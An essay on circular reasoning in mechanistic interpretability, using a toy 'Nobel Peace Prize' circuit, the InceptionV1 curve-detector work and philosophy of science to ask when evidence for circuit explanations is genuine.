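# Circular reasoning in the interpretation of neural network circuits

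## How circuits are read, and where the reasoning turns back on itself

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a trained network is a very large set of unexplained numbers, which researchers try to describe in terms a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, who began much of this work at OpenAI, compares the task to recovering readable code from a compiled program.

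Researchers often describe a network in terms of a circuit, which is a small part of the network together with an account of what each piece does. They tend to infer what a piece does from what they think the whole circuit is for, then cite the pieces as evidence that the circuit works as they supposed. This reasoning looks circular, and whether that is a problem depends on the details of the method.

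### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the colours of pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. The thousands of neurons in between come with no description of what they represent.

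Most current language models are transformers, which have a slightly different layout. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to that list. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much each position should count for another and adds a weighted mix of their contents. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, made of ordinary neurons, transforms the numbers at one position at a time. Apart from a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

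h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 encodes the input text, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP block in layer k. Since every component contributes a separate term, a researcher can take one term out, or swap it for another, and watch the output. (The later terms depend on the earlier ones, so the rest of the sum shifts too.)

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher interprets a neuron as tracking. Researchers often interpret a direction instead, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them.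 In work on transformers, the nodes of a circuit may also be whole attention heads or MLP blocks.

Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation not only to track a concept but also to be causally relevant to it, so that turning the activation up or down changes the behaviour associated with the concept. This is reasonable, but nobody can show that a direction is the feature for "blue" without first deciding which outputs are related to blue, so the definition of a part already depends on a view of the whole.

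### From a behaviour to an explanation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example that illustrates how researchers usually study a circuit. A language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and a researcher wants to know how.

A researcher begins by choosing a behaviour and describing it, for example by saying that the model completes the names of well-known prizes. This description is already a guess about the whole mechanism, made before she has measured anything. The model may have general machinery for prizes, it may have memorised one particular phrase, or it may use the same machinery for every stock phrase in English.

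Next she turns the description into data, usually a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a contrasting set that don't. Barez and colleagues explain that in one large line of circuit research, the dataset serves as the definition of the capability, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in different but equivalent examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. If two people studying the same behaviour find different circuits because they chose different prompts, at least part of each circuit reflects the prompts rather than the behaviour.

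The researcher then looks for the components that matter by removing or replacing them and measuring what happens, often by checking whether the model still gets the answer right. This treats correct performance as "what the network does". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) also tested circuits on prompts that the model gets wrong. One task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". On prompts that the small language model GPT-2 answered correctly, the circuits tested gave the same answer as the model 97.3 to 99.5% of the time. On prompts it got wrong, they agreed with it only 11.4 to 41.7% of the time. One of those circuits had been trained to match the model's full output distribution, so using a finer measure didn't fix the problem. The errors may come from elsewhere in the network, outside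 the mechanism for the task, but defending the circuits on that basis assumes that "the mechanism for the task" is whatever produces the right answers, which is the assumption in question.

The researcher then gives each component on her list a role. Software now does much of the searching for components, but Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe explaining them as still laborious and hard to standardise. They had language models propose a role for each component, test it by intervention and revise it, on 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components. The explanations were often useful, but validating them reliably remained the main obstacle. The task can influence which role the researcher proposes. If she is studying prizes, she will think of "detects the word Nobel" well before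 "detects a capital letter".

Finally, the researcher assembles the roles into an algorithm and tests it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which change one component at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which disrupt everything outside the proposed circuit at once and check that the behaviour survives. For confirmation, they recommend a wide range of prompts that changes every variable in the hypothesised circuit. This is good advice, but the list of variables comes from the hypothesis, so if nobody has thought of capital letters, the prompts will vary them only by luck.

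### Removing and replacing parts, with numbers

Suppose the mechanism for "Nobel Peace Prize" has just four units. Unit A is 1 if the previous word is "Nobel" and 0 otherwise. Unit B is 1 if the current word is "Peace" and 0 otherwise. Unit D is 1 whatever the input. Unit C combines them and serves as the model's score for "Prize":

C = max(0, A + B − D)

The score is max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 on "Nobel Peace" and max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 on "green chair".

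Ablation takes away a unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset; if half the prompts are "Nobel Peace" and half are unrelated lower-case pairs like "green chair", then A, B and C average 0.5 and D averages 1. Activation patching uses a value from a run on a different input. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, "Nobel Peace", and inserts an activation recorded on the corrupted prompt, "green chair", to see what breaks. Denoising goes the other way, with a clean activation inserted into the corrupted run, to see what comes back. These are the scores for "Prize" after each change:

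| Unit changed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation of D doubles the score, which makes D look important, while mean ablation and patching leave it unchanged. In a way both results are right, because the network needs the constant that D supplies, but D carries no information about the input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer patching to either, since it lets a researcher vary one thing while holding others fixed and tends to keep the network closer to its normal operating range.

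Denoising also misses A and B. C needs both, so restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Restoring C alone, however, brings back the whole behaviour. If C were 1 whenever either A or B was 1, noising would miss them instead, because corrupting one would leave the other to keep C at 1. Real networks contain backups of this kind. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and a component can easily pass one test and fail the other.

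An automated search can turn this into a wrong circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how a greedy denoising search handles an AND arrangement like the one above. The search first restores A. The output does not change, so the search drops A as irrelevant but leaves it at its clean value. It then restores B. Because A is already restored, the score rises from 0 to 1, and the search keeps B. It returns B and C; if it had started with B, it would have returned A and C. An interpreter who receives only B and C, and believes that they suffice for the behaviour, could reasonably give B the false label "detects the phrase Nobel Peace".

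Even the complete table doesn't settle what each component does. Suppose A responds to any previous word with a capital letter. Every number in the table would stay the same, because "Nobel" has a capital and the lower-case words don't. The experiments establish that A matters to the difference between these prompts, but a label for what A detects is a further claim that also applies to prompts outside the set. Testing "Greater Peace" would distinguish the two labels, because the score would be 0 if A detects "Nobel" and 1 if A detects capitals. Heimersheim and Nanda give a more realistic case. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that deal with the person, but not those that treat both sentences alike, such as whatever makes the answer a country.

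### The circle in *Zoom In*

In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah states outright that the parts of an image network depend on each other for their meaning. He likens an unexplained network to code full of variables with unknown definitions, and writes that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons". A weight of 0.8 between two neurons can't be interpreted until someone knows what each neuron responds to, such as short lines for the first and curves for the second. His method is to correctly understand all the neurons first, then the weights that connect them.

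The recipe avoids circularity as long as a researcher can finish the first step without the second. In *Zoom In*, from the same year, Olah and colleagues repeat that weights "become meaningful" once one knows which features they connect. But they also rely on circuits in three of their seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. The incoming weights look like a curve-detecting algorithm, later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, and a hand-written copy of the weights behaves much like the original. So they use the labels to interpret the weights, and they count the fact that the weights make sense as support for the labels. The argument from later neurons is the most vulnerable to circularity because those neurons need labels too, and one could defend the label "circle detector" by pointing out that the neuron uses curve detectors.

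The reasoning is not completely circular, though. The other four arguments concern how the neurons respond to images and don't rely on the weights, so the weights could in principle contradict a label based on those arguments. Nobody needs to guess what the inputs to the first layer mean either, because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. *Visualizing Weights*, a companion article, notes that researchers commonly published pictures of these first-layer weights, while hardly anyone looked at the weights in later layers. A researcher could start at the pixels and work inward, but how far that would get is uncertain. Olah counted about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons as understood quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers, which implies less than 30% in the later ones.

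Olah raised the worry himself, asking on one slide, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" Part of his answer was to edit the circuits. When his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence than a general fall in accuracy, because the errors occurred on the images that the detector's label implies. But the same errors would be expected if the neuron tracked something else found on right-facing animals. *Zoom In* states the general standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

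### Two orders of work

Later papers arrange the steps in two ways, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) named in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They treat an explanation as a pair (S, τ). S is the circuit, the "where", and τ supplies the "what" by mapping activations to the values of variables in an algorithm. In the toy network, τ could translate A = 1 as "the previous word is Nobel". A mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

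"Where-then-what" research finds the circuit first and interprets it afterwards. The usual score for a circuit is its circuit error, which is 1 minus the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives the same answer as the full network. A low error can support the claim that the circuit suffices for the behaviour on those inputs, but not the roles assigned to its parts, because τ is not used in the calculation. Relabelling A as a capital-letter detector would leave the circuit error unchanged. Yet a write-up that presents a circuit, an explanation of its parts and a low error encourages readers to treat the low error as evidence for the explanation. Consistency involves the labels, but the interpreter picks them after looking at the activations, and on the prompts in the toy example "Nobel" and "capital letter" are equally consistent.

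In "what-then-where" research, researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for a place in the network that matches it. They score the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of cases in which swapping internal states between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. For example, when they insert the value of A from a run on "green Peace" into a run on "Nobel Peace", the algorithm predicts that "Prize" will lose its score, and it does. An advantage of this approach is that the experiment also tests the labels. The circularity enters earlier, because researchers choose candidate algorithms that already produce the right answers. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidates to try, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand. Researchers then adjust τ until the algorithm fits, sometimes with the same kind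 of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks. A perfect score shows that the algorithm fits somewhere in the network, but it is weaker evidence for that algorithm if many others would fit after an equally free search. In very small networks, Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible algorithms did fit.

In both orders the evidence consists of agreement, between the roles of the parts and an account of the whole. Call the full account H, a rival account H′, and the observed agreement E. Then E favours H over H′ only if

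P(E | H) > P(E | H′)

that is, only if the agreement was more likely to turn up with H true than with H′ true. When a researcher's choice of behaviour, prompts, components and labels would have produced the same agreement under the rival, the two probabilities are equal and E favours neither. So which ways of making those choices leave the agreement a real chance of failing if the account is wrong? And when it survives, does it support the roles, the account of the whole, or only the claim that the two fit each other?

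## Philosophical arguments: when is a circle of interpretation vicious?

People who call circuit research circular may mean any of three problems. A researcher may need a view of the whole to make sense of the parts, which philosophers call the hermeneutic circle. She may use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, which neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping. Or she may trust a tool because it gives the results she expected, and then trust the results because they came from that tool, which the sociologist Harry Collins named the experimenter's regress. Solving one of these problems often doesn't solve the others. For example, testing the hypothesis on new data avoids double dipping, but a researcher with a mistaken view of the whole will use it to interpret the new data too.

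### Reading the parts through the whole

In the study of texts, the hermeneutic circle is the idea that readers interpret a sentence partly through what the book seems to be about, which they work out from its sentences. Mantzavinos's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Hermeneutics*, traces the idea to the philologist Friedrich Ast in 1808 and to an 1829 lecture by the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher. Grondin (2016) explains in *What is the hermeneutical circle?* that Schleiermacher was mostly describing what readers do. Later in the nineteenth century, scholars such as Wilhelm Dilthey came to see the circle as a defect because they worried that a reader's own assumptions could settle the result in advance. On Grondin's account, the circle is vicious when an interpretation only defends the interpreter's initial view.

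In *Zoom In*, the labels "curve detector" and "circle detector" can each be used as a reason for the other. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Mantzavinos quotes, described the same problem in interpreting texts, where a reader's grounds for one reading "can only be other readings".

This isn't a circular argument in the strict sense because, as Mantzavinos points out, nobody is proving a statement by assuming it or defining a word in terms of itself. He reports the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller's view that the circle is a problem of method, which astronomers face as much as literary critics do. To test a hypothesis, people need to agree on which statements count as facts and which belong to the background knowledge they use to interpret those facts. In circuit research, what counts as a fact changes with what is being studied. "This neuron detects curves" is a hypothesis while someone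 is studying the neuron, but it counts as a fact once she starts to interpret its outgoing weights.

Some philosophers go further and defend the circle. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), wrote that the decisive thing is not to get out of it but "to come into it in the right way". He held that all understanding starts from some anticipation, and that interpreters should work out their anticipations against the things themselves instead of accepting "fancies and popular conceptions". Grondin points out that Heidegger thereby concedes a circle can be bad, since otherwise his warning against bad anticipations would make no sense.

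Hans-Georg Gadamer (1960), in *Truth and Method*, applied the idea to reading. As soon as some meaning emerges from a text, a reader projects a meaning for the whole, which she keeps revising as she reads on. Gadamer calls her expectations prejudices, but he thinks she couldn't understand anything without them. This seems right about circuits as well. A researcher with no ideas about prizes would never think to compare "Nobel Peace" with "green Peace". Gadamer still holds that some prejudices are better than others. "Our own prejudice is properly brought into play by being put at risk," he writes, which is close to what a scientist would ask of a hypothesis.

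Gadamer leaves unclear how readers recognize a bad expectation. Grondin collects several hints from *Truth and Method* but doubts that they are enough. One is that a text does not support every reading. Another is that readers presume a text forms a complete unity, so they drop readings that conflict with this. A third is that time tends to separate fruitful prejudices from misleading ones.

The presumption of unity transfers badly from texts to neural networks. An author writes each passage for some purpose, so a reading that makes a passage pointless is probably mistaken. Training improves a network's overall performance, but it doesn't guarantee that each component contributes to the particular behaviour a researcher is studying, since a component may serve another task or none. A researcher who assumes that every component contributes will usually be able to find a role for each one,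 whether or not it plays one in that behaviour. But unlike a reader of Homer, she can remove a component and see whether the behaviour changes.

Scholars also disagree about the stage of inquiry at which the circle arises. Mantzavinos places it in the search for a hypothesis, where someone who doesn't understand an expression at once goes back and forth between its parts and the whole until she has a reading to try. He treats testing as a separate step, and a review of his book *Naturalistic Hermeneutics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that every field can test hypotheses by drawing out their consequences and comparing them with data. Dagfinn Føllesdal, Lars Walløe and Jon Elster, whom Mantzavinos also discusses, place the circle in the justification of an interpretation. If Mantzavinos is right, it doesn't matter how circuit researchers arrived at a label such as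 "detects Nobel", as long as someone tests it properly. But they often use one label to interpret the result of testing another, which makes the testing circular too.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew attention to a more ordinary mistake, circular analysis, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). A brain scan measures activity at thousands of locations. If researchers pick the locations that respond most strongly to faces, then use the same scans to report how strongly those locations respond, their estimate will be too high, because they have selected for random noise that raised the measurements along with any real effect.

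Suppose that none of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model matters for some behaviour, and that the measured effect of ablating each one is pure noise, normally distributed around zero. A researcher keeps the heads whose effects are in the top 5% of what noise would produce. She should expect to keep about seven, with an average effect of roughly 2.1 standard errors above zero. If she then tries to validate those heads on the same prompts, she will get the same average again, which looks like a solid result even though the expected average on fresh prompts is zero.

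A circular selection can be hard to recognize. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment that has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by how active they were before the experiment, and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some neurons were quiet at the start only by chance, and those would have become more active anyway. Researchers can also lose track of the order of their analyses. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they no longer remember which came first. The same could happen to anyone who spends a few weeks patching activations in a notebook.

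Selection can also hide a result. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of how brain regions coordinate during the recall of personal memories, avoided this problem by analysing connections across the whole brain instead of only among regions with increased activity. Most of the more active regions were almost absent from the networks it found. A circuit search that first discards every component with a small individual effect could miss a mechanism in the same way.

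The standard solution is to select on one set of data and test on another. When that is impractical, researchers can sometimes select by a criterion that ignores the difference they want to test. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) study such a method for electrical recordings of the brain in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*. The analyst chooses a time window from the average over all trials, regardless of condition. A circuit researcher might similarly rank heads by the size of their output over pooled clean and corrupted prompts before comparing the two sets.

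Neither remedy removes a confound that the old and new data share. Ten thousand new prompts from the same template would still not show whether unit A in the toy network detects "Nobel" or capital letters.

### Trusting the instrument

Collins developed the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985), with gravitational waves as his main case. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detectors, large aluminium bars, were picking up these waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were bad. A good detector registers waves if there are any, so physicists needed to know whether there were waves before they could say which detectors were good. But they needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves. Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle the matter, and that the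 physicists closed the debate partly by other means, such as persuasion.

In interpretability the instrument is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. Researchers commonly conclude that an SAE works if its entries make sense to people, as when an entry is active on text about bridges. They may then cite the entries as evidence that the network represents those concepts. But if the network had stored its information in some other form, the SAE would still have returned a dictionary, and people would still have recognised some entries.

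Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use SAEs as an example of what philosophers call theory-ladenness, the dependence of observations on theory. An SAE learns features from data, but anyone who trains one already assumes that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at a time. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such assumptions unavoidable, because without any there would be no basis for choosing among the many ways to split up the activations. That is a good reason to make assumptions, but the output can't count as evidence for them, because an SAE built on them describes activations as sums of a few directions whatever network it is applied to.

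Simpler tools such as ablation raise the problem too. In the toy network, zero ablation made the constant unit D look important and mean ablation did not. A researcher who expects only A, B and C to matter will be tempted to conclude that mean ablation is the better method, and then to cite its results as evidence that only A, B and C matter.

The usual reply to Collins is calibration. Weber's critics put electrical pulses of known size into their detectors and checked that they could find them. Collins answered that this assumes gravitational waves affect a detector much as electrical pulses do. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration together with other checks gave the physicists good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Franklin's argument about the physics seems stronger, because others can examine any assumption that someone can state. Interpretability researchers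 can calibrate by building a mechanism into a network and asking whether the tool finds it. This assumes that the mechanisms people build resemble those that training produces.

### Borrowing from the theory under test

Scientists often have to use one part of a theory to test another. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this is harmless under a condition he called bootstrapping. Roughly, evidence tests a hypothesis if scientists can use the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the evidence, and if the same calculation could have produced a counterexample had the evidence been different.

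A hypothesis can be used in its own test, as the gas law PV = kT shows. The law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a sealed quantity of gas through an unknown constant k. Suppose a scientist measures P = 100, V = 3 and T = 300 in some units, and uses the law to calculate k = 1. This doesn't test the law, because some value of k would have fitted any measurement. She then expands the gas to V = 6 at the same temperature. With k = 1, the law implies P = 50, so measuring the pressure again tests the law, because the gauge could easily show a different value.

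The toy network for "Nobel Peace Prize" has a similar contrast. Its score for "Prize" is C = max(0, A + B − D), where D is always 1. An interpreter believes that A detects "Nobel" and that C detects the two words together, and infers that B must detect "Peace". To confirm this, she runs "Nobel Peace", reads off A = 1 and C = 1, and finds that B = 1. But the formula and the first two readings already imply that B = 1, and B would also be 1 if it detected the whole phrase "Nobel Peace". A better test is to run "green Peace", where B will be 1 if it detects "Peace" and 0 if it detects the phrase. She still uses her interpretation of the whole network to predict what B should do, but this test could show that the prediction is wrong.

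Glymour's condition is too easy to meet. David Christensen showed in 1983 that, with a suitably contrived theory, plainly irrelevant evidence could pass as a test. Circuit research has a similar weakness in the mapping τ from activations to the variables of an algorithm. If τ is fixed, some activations would count against it, so Glymour's condition holds. But a researcher who adjusts τ freely to fit may be able to accommodate any activations at all. A real test therefore requires that the whole procedure, including the choice of τ, could have failed.

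Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a longer way out of a circle. Checking that mercury expands evenly with temperature requires a thermometer that has already passed such a check, and at first nobody had one. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that certain liquids expand when they get hotter. They could then use instruments based on those liquids to correct the feeling. For example, the same lukewarm water feels different to a chilled hand and a warmed one, and people came to trust the instrument over their hands. Scales with fixed points followed, and then better thermometers. In this process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, each stage builds on the one before and can still correct it.

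In the 1840s, Victor Regnault had no true temperatures to compare his thermometers with, so he tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities. A type of thermometer could therefore fail his test even though nobody knew the true temperature.

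Researchers can apply Regnault's test to circuit methods, and some methods do badly. Two equivalent sets of prompts can yield substantially different circuits, as noted in the earlier discussion of *Certified Circuits*. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, collect similar findings about SAEs. The details of the concepts in an SAE's dictionary depend on its training data, and in one case a refusal feature that researchers had found with chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Passing the test would show less than failing it does, because a method could pass and still be wrong, just as two thermometers can share an error. Chang claims only that iteration can improve measurement by standards such as precision and consistency, not that it must arrive at the truth. Iteration may also correct nothing, as can happen when a researcher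 keeps adjusting labels and circuits to suit each other.

### Experiments from below and from above

Biologists routinely use the whole to understand the parts. For example, they explain what a heart valve does by describing its role in circulation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers should think in the same way. They adopt philosophers' definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, along with the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up" when studying one. On this view, the common contrast between studying a network's insides and studying its behaviour is misleading, because a part's function is its contribution to the behaviour. Any account of a part must therefore depend on an account of the whole, which could itself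 be wrong.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver offered a more exact rule for deciding what belongs to a mechanism. By his criterion of mutual manipulability, a component belongs if it is part of the system, some intervention on it changes the behaviour, and some intervention on the behaviour changes it. Neuroscientists run experiments in both directions. They damage or stimulate a brain region and watch what the animal does, and they give the animal a task and record from the region.

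In a neural network, ablation and patching work from below, and changing the prompt while recording activations works from above. The two directions catch different errors. Setting D to zero changes the toy network's score, but changing the prompt never changes D, so the criterion treats D as a background condition, much as a power supply isn't part of a computer program. Suppose there is also a unit F that copies C but has no outgoing connections. F responds perfectly to the right prompts, so an interpreter who only recorded activations could easily mistake it for the unit that produces the answer. Intervening on F would show that it doesn't affect the output.

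The main philosophical objection concerns interventions from above. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts by the same act, since the whole consists of them. An experimenter who intervenes on the behaviour and sees a component change therefore can't conclude that the first change explains the second. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by restating the relation in causal terms, so that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on the causal path from the input that starts the behaviour to the output. This suits neural networks well, because an experimenter intervenes from above just by changing the prompt. A practical objection remains, which is that a component may contribute to the behaviour and still fail the test from below if a backup takes over when someone removes it.

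Even when the criterion works perfectly, it shows only whether a part belongs to the circuit, not what the part detects. Unit A passes in both directions whether it detects "Nobel" or capital letters.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers borrow coordinated strategies from the life sciences: decomposition, which splits a behaviour into sub-functions; localization, which assigns a sub-function to a part; and recomposition, which rebuilds the system from what they have learned. They warn that relying on visualisations, which leave the researcher many choices, invites confirmation bias, and they call for several sources of evidence. Their case study is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. A neuron that responds to photographs of curved things might be detecting a limited set of familiar objects rather than curves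 in general, so the researchers tested it on artificial curves with different colours and fills.

That experiment is a better model than the general advice because its artificial curves could distinguish between two particular readings. Several sources of evidence help only if they could have disagreed, and an interpreter who decomposes the behaviour in the wrong way can go on to localize and recompose the wrong parts.

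Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Checking the intermediate steps is an improvement on scores based only on the output. But a step such as "the previous word is Nobel" must be translated into numbers before it can be compared with activations, and the researcher is again free to choose the translation.

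They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. Unit A meets all three for "the previous word is Nobel". Its activation matches the presence of the word in the prompts, ablating the unit lowers the score, and setting A = 1 in a run on "green Peace" makes the network favour "Prize". On those prompts, it also meets all three for "the previous word has a capital letter". The conditions rule out many labels, but choosing between those that remain requires comparing them.

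### A test from likelihoods

Bayes' rule makes this comparison explicit. For an explanation H, a rival H′ and a result E:

P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)] × [P(H) / P(H′)]

The fraction on the left is the odds on H against H′ after the result, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a result supports H against H′ only if this ratio is above 1.

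Suppose that an automated search adds components to a circuit until it reproduces 95% of the network's performance, and then stops. A researcher reports a faithfulness of 0.95 in support of her account of what the components do. But the search was going to reach 0.95 whether her account was right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. (The size of the circuit might tell her something, if her account implies that five components are enough and the rival implies fifty.)

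Now suppose she predicts how the network will respond to "Greater Peace". She gives the predicted result a probability of 0.9 if A detects "Nobel" and 0.2 if it detects capital letters. If she sees the result, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and even odds become 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.82 for "Nobel". A test that can raise her confidence this much must also be able to lower it, and if she doesn't see the result, the ratio is 0.1/0.8 and the probability of "Nobel" falls to about 0.11.

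Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the ratio stays at 1 for an entire dataset. When a translation model chooses a grammatical gender in Spanish, a certain neuron makes it choose the masculine. In the imagined training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an objectionable bias. If it detects that the person is male, it is working as it should. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two descriptions, but one sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

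This also explains why searching freely for a label weakens the evidence. Suppose an interpreter tries ten labels on a test that a correct label passes with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If all ten are wrong and their results are independent, at least one will pass with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If one of the ten is correct, that probability is about 0.99. Finding a label that passes therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which raises the probability that one of the ten is correct from 0.5 to about 0.53. The interpreter can recover most of the lost evidence by testing that label again on new prompts that separate it from the others.

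Data can support an explanation that someone thought of after seeing them, provided that the method used to reach the explanation would probably not have produced such a good fit if the explanation were false. Predicting in advance is valuable mainly because it makes this condition easy to check.

A prediction usually follows from several labels combined with an account of the whole circuit, so when it fails, any of these could be wrong. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to find out which, because they can read every intermediate value. If the network unexpectedly favours "Prize" after "Greater Peace", the researcher can look at A, and if A is 1, the label "detects Nobel" is wrong.

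What she learns depends on which rival labels she considers. A third possibility is that A detects any prize name, and so would respond to "Pulitzer" as well as "Nobel". The "Greater Peace" result has the same probability, 0.9, under this label as under "Nobel". If the three labels start out equally probable, then after the result "Nobel" and "any prize name" each have a probability of 0.45, and capital letters has 0.10. The result is considerable evidence against capital letters, but it doesn't help her choose between the other two.

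*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes a kind of circularity that reuses existing knowledge instead of noise. It occurs when researchers compare a speculative hypothesis with a strawman rather than with a benchmark model that captures what the field already knows. The equivalent in circuit research is to show that a circuit beats a random selection of components. That result is expected under almost any account of the network, including one in which some components are generally important for producing fluent text. Williams and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, which is to study unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. A signature is a result that would be surprising if the network used a different algorithm.

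Researchers can often say what their own explanation predicts, but P(E | H′) is harder to estimate because it depends on how often their methods would give the same result if the explanation were false. They can estimate it for some rivals by running the same analysis where the proposed mechanism is known to be absent, as neuroscientists did when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They can't do this for rivals that nobody has thought of, so a ratio of 4.5 against the capital-letters explanation doesn't show that the evidence favors their explanation as strongly over every other rival. Williams and colleagues would not expect a single correct decomposition to survive in any case, and they judge decompositions by how useful they are for understanding, prediction and control. But showing that a decomposition is useful for prediction also requires evidence that its predictions could have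 failed.

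## Observation: curve detectors and the meaning of a neuron

Researchers can learn a good deal about a neuron without changing the network, by giving the network images and recording when the neuron is active. The fullest early attempt to establish what a neuron means began this way, with ten neurons in InceptionV1 that Olah's team called curve detectors. These neurons are in an early layer named mixed3b, and each responds to curved lines and boundaries at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. InceptionV1 applies every neuron at many positions in an image, so each activation describes one patch of the image.

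Calling a neuron a curve detector can mean several things. It is fairly easy to show that the patch contains a curve when one of these neurons is highly active, but harder to show that the curve causes the activation, rather than something that usually accompanies curves. The team also claimed that the neurons respond to curves of many kinds, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every angle.

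Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for the label "curve detector". The first four use optimised images, photographs, drawings and rotated photographs respectively, and the other three use the circuit.

### Optimised images

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this always produced curves, even when Olah and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety. They say this establishes a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron more active.

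The method can also distinguish between things that occur together in photographs. In his slides, Olah asks whether another neuron detects dog heads or only snouts, which is hard to tell from pictures of dogs. The optimised image had a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which favours the interpretation that the neuron detects dog heads.

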